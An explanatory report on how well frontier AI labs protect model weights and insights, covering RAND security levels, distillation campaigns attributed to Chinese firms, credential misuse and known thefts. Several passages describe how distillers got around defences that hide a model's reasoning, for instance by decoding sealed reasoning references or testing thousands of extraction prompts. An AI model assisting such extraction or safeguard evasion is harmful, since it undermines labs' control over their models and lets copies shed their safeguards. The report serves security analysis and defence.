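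A lab could come closer to SL5 when protecting the weights of a model it keeps in storage than one it sells. RAND's isolated network is for models that the lab isn't offering to customers, because a model in public use has to be connected to the outside world. In 2024, RAND said that protecting a model in public use to SL5 would need further research and development.

Both kinds of protection take years to prepare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may eventually need ISL4 or ISL5 to start early on secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, and they expect some of these measures to require government help.

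### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

In both studies, the experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. For weights, they also strongly supported confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program is using it, though RAND said in 2024 that it wasn't yet ready for production. For insights, they agreed that labs should compartmentalize information and pay close attention to staff, including those who leave.

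They disagreed much more about how to stop a state from stealing weights. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power. Limits on outgoing data were especially contentious. Supporters considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, but opponents said they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The calculation from Brown and colleagues' assumptions supports a middle view, in which tight limits can make theft much slower but compression may let thieves recover a good part of the lost time.

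On how to protect insights, the experts divided partly by profession. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and rooms shielded against radio signals were necessary or worth the money. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Opinions in the 2024 study followed a similar pattern, varying little on digital attacks but a lot on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence.

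Each group may be generalising from the attacks it knows. Intelligence officers have seen operations that never became public, so their view deserves to be taken seriously, but outsiders can't check it. A lab worried mainly about criminals can probably side with the cybersecurity specialists, since a gang has little reason to bug a meeting room when a stolen password would do. For a lab worried about a leading state, the intelligence view seems safer. Listening in becomes more attractive as the lab closes off the easier digital routes, and an attacker with $10 million and a year to spend can afford it.

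Experts on both sides of the productivity dispute generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security measures would seriously disrupt work. They disagreed about whether a lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption, and security expertise alone can't settle that question.

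## Can an adversary get the capability without breaking in?

Most of RAND's security measures keep outsiders away from a lab's files and staff. But a lab that sells access to a model has to send its output to customers, who can save it and use it to train their own model, a method called distillation. In 2026, American developers accused some of China's best-known AI companies of doing this on a huge scale. An adversary can also use the lab's model through a stolen or borrowed account. Either method could make stealing the weights unnecessary, even though it doesn't give the adversary the weights themselves.

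### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. A company that wants to distil a coding agent starts by giving the teacher thousands of programming tasks. It records each task, everything the teacher writes, and the result of every tool call.

The company then filters the records. It can run the tests on each finished program and discard the failures, or ask a model to grade the attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, alleges that Zhipu used Claude to clean the reasoning it had extracted from Claude.

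Finally, the company trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each token, the student receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty from 2.3 to 0.7. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to lower this penalty, and after many adjustments the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

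In the original form of distillation, LawAI explains, developers trained the student model on the probability the teacher assigned to each candidate token. A customer who receives only text sees just the token the teacher chose, so the student learns less from each transcript.

Some companies want training tasks from the teacher model as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes labs using Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, but reinforcement learning rewards any method that works, including those the teacher didn't use.

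### What the copy acquires and what it misses

The most useful outputs show how the teacher reached its answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a problem, may contain thousands of tokens that show how to divide the problem up and check each part. An agent's transcript does the same for longer jobs. In a coding job, it shows which files the agent read first and what it did when a test failed, which the finished code doesn't reveal.

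Distillation can transfer skills beyond the subjects in the transcripts. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the transcripts contained little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over, so the distilled model's developer would have to add new ones.

The student's capability still depends on its own architecture, size and earlier training. Like stolen weights, the student doesn't include the lab's training code or research records, though the transcripts can reveal something about how the teacher was trained to work. And a company can distil only a model it can query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

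### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its response, so an agent working on a single task can produce hundreds. Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of distillation that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

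In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The letter counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report raised the figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million and made allegations against six other companies. It gives counts for five of the seven:

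| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. If both are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have later traced to Alibaba some earlier traffic that it had missed in June.

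According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three generations of its Qwen models. It also had Claude help build reinforcement-learning environments and research model architecture, so some of the 151 million exchanges were ordinary engineering work rather than training material.

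Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly collected transcripts from their own customers. Someone who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi would get a reply from Claude, and Moonshot would save at least some of these exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and forwarded some of their requests to Claude. This gave both companies a large supply of tasks from real users, which are hard to invent.

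Anthropic says the forwarded requests also contained customers' secrets, including live passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from Chengdu. The Chinese business publication Caixin made this exposure of Chinese users' data the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Companies can also collect Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. The September report says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resell access to Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

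### What the accused say

The Chinese government has answered more fully than the companies. On 8 September, several US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of distillation. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry was not responding to the detailed allegations about forwarded requests, which Anthropic published in its report a day later.

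The state-owned *Global Times* covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper when the article was published. The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely used way to compress models and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime and other companies.

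The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that labs routinely distil their own models. But this doesn't address the allegation that the companies used false identities, stolen payment cards and other people's credentials to get access. LawAI similarly argues that distillation differs from stealing a model and that policy should target illegitimate access. On that view, buying transcripts from a reseller is harder to judge than running thousands of fake accounts, because the buyer may never have dealt with the lab.

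### How much has distillation helped?

Nearly all the public figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The US advisory gives Anthropic's claims some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the labs. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies say how much the accused companies' models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

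Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an outside assessment of the February accusations, judged that DeepSeek had used Claude too little to have more than a negligible effect on its V4 model, and that the use was probably the work of a small team. Moonshot, with over 3.4 million exchanges, and MiniMax, with over 13 million, had used Claude much more broadly. The judgement about DeepSeek may not apply to its later models, since its alleged traffic over two weeks in July was about three-quarters of the February total for all three companies.

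Anthropic's internal threshold gives some idea of how much material a distiller needs. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's report, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. If a typical transcript contained 100 exchanges, an illustrative figure, Alibaba at its peak would have collected 10,000 transcripts in about eight hours, while Xiaomi's whole campaign would have yielded about 4,000. This suggests that Alibaba had far more material than it needed and that Xiaomi may not have had enough.

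Even the largest campaign could not replace a model's main training. If each of the 151 million exchanges gave Alibaba a thousand tokens of Claude's writing, the total would be about 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of what DeepSeek used to train V4. Distillation can save a developer much of the work of later training, especially creating tasks and example solutions, but the developer still needs a good base model and the chips to train it.

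The companies' persistence also suggests that the transcripts were useful. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. It probably would not have done so if the transcripts made no difference, though Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have wanted to give their customers better answers. Measuring how much the transcripts helped would require training the same base model with and without them, and only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

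### Hiding the reasoning

Labs have responded by showing customers less of how their models work. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default replaced Claude's reasoning with a summary. It later began paraphrasing connector text, the remarks an agent makes between tool calls, such as why a test failed and what it will try next. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens in fewer words.

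To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from real use and measured how much they improved. ai.rud.is reports the results by subject:

| Subject of the test | Effect of the defences on the student's improvement |
|---|---|
| Coding as an agent | Clearly smaller improvement |
| Hacking | Clearly smaller improvement |
| Biology | Mixed results |

The difference may arise because coding and hacking agents learn from long sequences of actions, while much of what a student model could learn about biology is in the final answers, which customers still see in full.

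*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also found that hiding the original reasoning works. Simply instructing a model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces greatly weakened distillation, and the teacher performed as well as before or better. The rewriting could also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that shows up in any student trained on the text. A lab could use it to identify a copy, but only after the copy had been trained.

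These tests cover only distillers who accept the altered text, and a determined one will try to recover the original. Anthropic's report described the company's defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. As of mid-July, the paraphrasing protected only Fable 5, while the campaigns mostly targeted the older Opus models.

The September report describes several successful workarounds. One lab tested over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature that lets Claude continue from its earlier reasoning. Customers receive a sealed reference to the hidden text, and the two companies made Claude turn the reference back into the text in a new session. Anthropic has since restricted what new accounts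 can change in the part of a conversation that precedes the reasoning.

OpenAI had a related problem. Its servers compress long conversations into encrypted items, and in October 2026 researchers at Xint reported a flaw in this process that let them move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that this could make it cheaper to distil a competing model. Anthropic and OpenAI had both given customers a sealed version of the reasoning because agents need continuity, and in both cases the protection was weaker than it appeared.

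Labs also try to keep distillers from getting accounts. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks suspicious requests and can ask users to prove their identity. Distillers are hard to spot because resellers mix distillation with ordinary traffic. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

Because of these defences, honest customers see less of what their agents are doing and why. The defences probably slow distillation and make the copies worse, but they haven't stopped it.

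### Using the model through somebody else's account

An adversary who only wants to use a frontier model doesn't need to copy it. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters who stole AI credentials from their victims and used one of these credentials for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They didn't have to buy any chips, and someone else paid for their use of the model.

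Stolen credentials can also give access to models that the public can't buy. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a credential. ai.rud.is reports that it worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the loophole the same day.

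The contractors could use Mythos Preview, but they did not get its weights or any customer data. They could not retrain the model or keep it, and they lost access when Anthropic acted. Still, they had to do far less than someone stealing the weights would. A supplier's system already had a working connection, so they did not have to reach the servers that store the model or move a terabyte of data unnoticed.

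They could in principle have kept something more lasting by saving transcripts to distil the model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, names distillation as by far the biggest worry about the incident. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would mean starting one about every two minutes, which a simple program could do if the platform had no rate limit below that. But Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low, and thousands of automated requests would have been hard to miss. Anthropic later said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which also suggests the risk was low.

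### Does closing the cheap routes encourage theft?

Anthropic's August risk report argues that the company's own defences make weight theft more attractive. As ai.rud.is summarises the argument, identity checks on customers and measures against distillation make it harder to use a model without safeguards by other means.

Defences against distillation can push an attacker towards theft only if theft was already worth attempting. Suppose a company could gain $250 million from distillation after costs, and $100 million from stealing the weights after allowing for the expense and the risk of exposure. If it had to choose, it would distil. If new defences cut the gain from distillation to $50 million, theft would become the better choice. But if theft would have lost the company money from the start, it would carry on distilling or give up.

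An attacker might also distill a model and steal its weights. The weights would add less to a good distilled copy than to a poor one, so a worse copy increases the incentive to steal them. The size of that increase depends on how many attackers are able to steal weights but have so far held back because distillation was good enough.

So far, distillers who met resistance seem to have looked for an easier model to query. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is only modest evidence against Anthropic's argument, since a report on the misuse of accounts might not reveal an attempt to steal weights. But it suggests that one lab's defences will mostly shift distillation to other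 labs until those labs have similar defences.

If every lab closed the route, the weights would become more useful to distillers. A company with a stolen copy could read the full reasoning and the probability of every token, and could collect as many transcripts as its chips allowed. None of the defences, including account bans, would affect it.

The argument is strongest for models that outsiders can't query. thezvi reports that Anthropic has one, called Model 2 in the risk report, which it intends to keep for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rival that wants a model this good at AI research can't distil it through fake accounts, so it would have to steal the weights, get an insider's access, or wait until it could build something similar. Keeping such a model private probably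 encourages theft more than paraphrasing the output of a model that anyone can pay to use.

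## What has actually been stolen or leaked?

People have taken or exposed AI companies' secrets several times since 2022, and these cases give some evidence of what thieves want and can reach. The table's list of eight cases is incomplete, so counts based on it are only a rough guide. It excludes distillation, because a distiller collects text that the lab itself sends to customers.

| Date | Victim | Asset | Route | Who took or exposed it | Known consequence |
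|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | Insider copied them | Engineer Linwei Ding | Prison sentence, US sanctions |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of its technology | Hacker entered a staff forum | Reportedly a private individual | None public |
| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Someone posted a shared copy online | Unknown | Anyone could run the models |
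| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | Someone posted a shared copy online | Employee of a customer | Anyone could run the model |
| July 2025 | xAI | Source code (alleged) | Insider copied it | Engineer Xuechen Li (alleged) | Restraining order, criminal investigation |
| March 2026 | Mercor | Contractors' data, possibly labs' training data | Hackers tampered with free software | Lapsus$ claims responsibility | Meta paused work, contractors sued |
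| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Code source | Packaging mistake | Anthropic | Thousands of copies |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview | Flaw in a data-collection platform | Contractors | About two weeks of access |

Two cases involve weights, two involve source code and two involve technical know-how. Of the other two, one involves temporary use of a model and the other involves training data, if the reports about Mercor are right. Only the Claude Code leak clearly involved scaffolding, though xAI's code may have included some.

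In two cases insiders copied files, in two outsiders hacked in, and in two someone posted a copy that the developer had shared. Of the other two cases, one was Anthropic's own mistake, and in the other the contractors used a flaw. An outsider broke into a lab's own systems only once, and that hacker got into a discussion forum.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over about the next eleven months, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. That averages about six pages a day, far too little for a limit on outgoing data to block.

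The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. This is know-how for training and running models, so it is closer to algorithmic insights than to weights or scaffolding. It also suited Ding's plans, which a Google model's weights would have done little to advance. While still at Google, he was setting up an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

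Ding was able to take the files without hacking anything. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs. His lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and argued that Google had protected them too poorly for them to count as trade secrets. The jury convicted him, but if the lawyers' figure is right, Google fell far short of the compartmentalization that RAND recommends for valuable insights.

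Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, about a year and a half after the copying began, when it learned that he had presented his startup to investors at a public event in China. A thief who wasn't publicly promoting a startup might have gone undetected for longer. Prosecutors said Ding had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was away.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice announced it as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction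 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

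In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese startups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that a 2023 law requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions don't show that anyone used the files to build anything. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding skip much of the work of designing a supercomputer, but his lawyer told the jury that he never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them.

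### OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing anonymous sources, and Jackson (2024) summarises its account in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*.

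The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 apparently did not get any training data, algorithms, results or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. But even knowing which approaches OpenAI's researchers were pursuing could have helped a rival.

OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It saw no need to because the hacker had not stolen any information about customers or partners, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The public learned of the theft about fifteen months after the staff did, and only because someone told a newspaper.

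GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* describes the hacker as a private individual and reports that employees worried about foreign governments doing the same. The worry seems reasonable, because if one person working alone could read the forum, a government agency with more people and time could too, and it would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

### xAI's code

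The xAI case involves a lab's own source code, but most of the public account comes from xAI, which makes the Grok models. Xuechen Li was one of its first twenty or so engineers, with access to all parts of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares the same day. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

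xAI says Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports the accusation that he took the "entire code base".

The complaint includes weights in a general list of xAI's trade secrets, but describes what Li copied only as "cutting-edge AI technologies". Grok's weights would have been an odd thing to take to OpenAI, which already had strong models and could hardly have sold somebody else's as its own. Source code would be more useful to an engineer changing jobs, because it shows how a competitor solved problems the new employer also faces.

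xAI took 17 days to notice the copying. A routine review of security logs revealed it on 11 August, ten days after Li's last day at work, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI found out much faster than Google did with Ding, but still too late to prevent the loss. Also on 11 August, Li allegedly changed the password of an account that held some of the files, which hindered xAI's later attempt to search it.

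In a separate lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging xAI's employees to steal. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) replied that Li had never worked at OpenAI and that xAI had not alleged that he gave OpenAI the code. In the same lawsuit, xAI accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code, but by its own account he deleted it before starting at OpenAI.

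Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI revise its claims. She ruled that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Employers can therefore still ask such questions, and know-how can move between labs through the answers without anyone copying a file.

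xAI claims that the secrets Li took could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. A company suing for theft has every reason to choose a high figure, and the truth may never come out. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from a law firm, argues that nobody may be able to tell whether a piece of stolen code contributed to a model's abilities without deep access to the other company's systems, data and development history.

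### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a $10 billion startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor, which used LiteLLM, confirmed a breach, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

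The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The labs' reactions show they thought they might have lost something, though a cautious customer would probably do the same before knowing what the hackers had. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects.

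The exposure of personal data is better established. Contractors have filed at least seven class actions over material that includes biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some of the screenshots may also show the contractors' tasks, which would reveal some of the labs' training data.

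The Mercor breach is weak evidence that thieves want training data, because the hackers may have discovered what Mercor had only after they got in. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the LiteLLM attack affected thousands of firms and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed the Mercor breach. The breach is better evidence of what thieves can reach. RAND's experts had judged tampering with open-source software feasible for every class of attacker, and here it gave hackers a way into a company that worked for at least three major AI developers.

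### Two leaks of shared weights

The two leaks of weights are older, and both involved copies the developer had already given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

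Both leaks show how little control a developer has over a copy of its weights that somebody else holds, which is why RAND counts outside organisations' premises among the places where weights need protection. They don't show that anyone can get weights out of a lab that keeps every copy on its own servers.

The LLaMA leak also shows how quickly people can use leaked weights. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. It is much harder to say what anybody gained from Google's chip files or the posts on OpenAI's forum. That doesn't prove the weights were worth more, because the hobbyists shared their results openly, while a company that benefits from a stolen method has no reason to say so.

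### Thefts that never become public

None of the eight cases involves the weights of a leading closed model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group trying to make SL5 achievable, treats the theft of such weights as a risk and uses the Google case as the example of an actual theft. The labs may have protected their weights well, or few of the people able to steal them may have wanted to. Someone may also have stolen them, and the victim doesn't know or hasn't said so.

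The cases in the table are poor evidence against that last possibility, because some thefts are much more likely to become public than others. As an invented example, suppose that ten insiders and ten state agencies had each stolen something from an AI lab, and that each insider theft had a 20% chance of becoming public and each state theft a 2% chance. On average, two of the insider thefts would become public, and there would be an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of the state thefts did. The public could then see two insider thefts and no state thefts, as in the table, even though the two kinds were equally common.

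State thefts are harder to detect, partly because a good intelligence service tries to leave no trace. An insight leaked in conversation, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasize, also leaves hardly any trace, unlike the file copying by Ding and Li.

The victim also has to disclose the theft. Mercor's breach affected tens of thousands of people whose personal data the company held, so it would have been hard to keep secret. The OpenAI hacker took technical details but no customer data, and OpenAI told only its staff and board. Thefts of know-how are therefore probably underreported.

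Court cases add a bias towards insiders. Prosecutors can arrest an engineer who lives in California, and a company can sue a former employee, but neither can do much about an intelligence officer in another country. Proving a state's involvement is difficult even with a suspect in court, as the Ding trial showed. The acquittal on espionage means only that prosecutors failed to prove what Ding intended or knew. China's government may still have been interested in Google's chips.

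People also take what they can reach. Li had code on his laptop, and Ding could open files that much of Google could open. Either might have found a complete set of weights much harder to copy, so these cases are better evidence of which assets labs leave within reach of their staff than of which asset is most valuable.

The bias can also make the problem look bigger than it is. Victims and prosecutors have reasons to exaggerate, and in both the Google and xAI cases, courts rejected some of the most serious accusations. A stolen file may also be useless, which would rarely make the news.

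Whether the public learns of a weight theft depends largely on what the thief does with the weights. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became public because people posted the weights online. A government that stole a model and ran it on its own isolated computers would give outsiders nothing to notice, and could keep using it undetected unless the lab found the theft in its own logs.

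## How well are the labs protected, and where are they weakest?

Known thefts are weak evidence of whether a lab could stop a capable state, because a state's theft might never become public. Reviews of the labs' defences are better evidence. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders, and only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states.

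### How solid is the rating?

The newspaper got the rating from two unnamed people, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

That objection is reasonable, but better access could have moved the rating in either direction. Reviewers without inside access may miss a defence that the lab keeps quiet about, but they may also miss a forgotten backup of the weights or an alarm that nobody answers.

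Brianna Rosen, who has studied security at both companies and used to work for the White House's National Security Council, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). RAND thanks both Neuberger and Anthropic's Jason Clinton for their help with the 2024 study behind the scale, so Anthropic can't easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders.

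The rating covers only weights, so a lab could reach SL3 and still leave its source code and research notes poorly protected. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that the main fear is the theft of the models themselves rather than a leak of users' conversations.

### The attackers Anthropic doesn't claim to stop

Anthropic's own account of its security roughly matches the rating. According to ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who combine several zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

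Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) defines these groups more precisely. It excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

The last exclusion is broad, because under this definition even an ordinary engineer counts as "sophisticated" if the job involves those systems, not just a trained spy. SL3 is supposed to include protection against insiders, so a company that doesn't promise to stop its own engineers probably falls a little short of it, as Rosen says. The company may still have defences that make such a theft difficult.

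Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, is the company's own category and not RAND's SL3. thezvi notes that weight security was still at ASL-3 in August, and quotes Anthropic's plan for "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic intends to complete significant projects of this kind by the time AI can greatly accelerate AI research. That may be soon, because Anthropic's internal Model 2 already scores 62.8% on a test where the company thinks about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

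### Other companies' computers

Anthropic doesn't own all the machines that hold its weights. According to the February report, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this conflicts with the company's promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, since those three companies could have such teams. On this view, the weights are no more secure than the cloud companies' systems.

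One possible answer is that a technician who can touch a server may not be able to read what is on it. Another is that Anthropic promises to withstand most attempts, not all. Outsiders can't judge these answers without knowing how the cloud companies restrict their own staff.

The problem is likely to grow. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects more openings for attackers as it takes on computing capacity from providers whose security varies. In April 2025, Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study by outside experts who considered all the new American AI data centres vulnerable. The study had circulated inside the White House.

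### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. These recommendations don't show what level Google has achieved.

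OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" and sets security requirements for each. It is hard to translate into RAND's terms, which are based on the attacker rather than the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's admissions therefore don't show that its security is worse than its rivals'. But if Google's recommendation is about right, any lab close to automating its research needs SL4, and the two labs in the *Financial Times* report are at least one level below that.

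### Anthropic's ten controls

The February report describes ten controls that protect weights, and ai.rud.is lists the same ten from August. The last column of the table is an inference from how each control works.

| Control | How it protects weights | What else it could protect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice | Full training datasets, but not code or documents |
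| Two-person approval | A second employee must agree before anyone gets access | Other files that people seldom need |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices refuse to run unknown programs | Everything on those devices |
| Hardware security keys | A fake login page can't capture a usable login | Everything behind a login |
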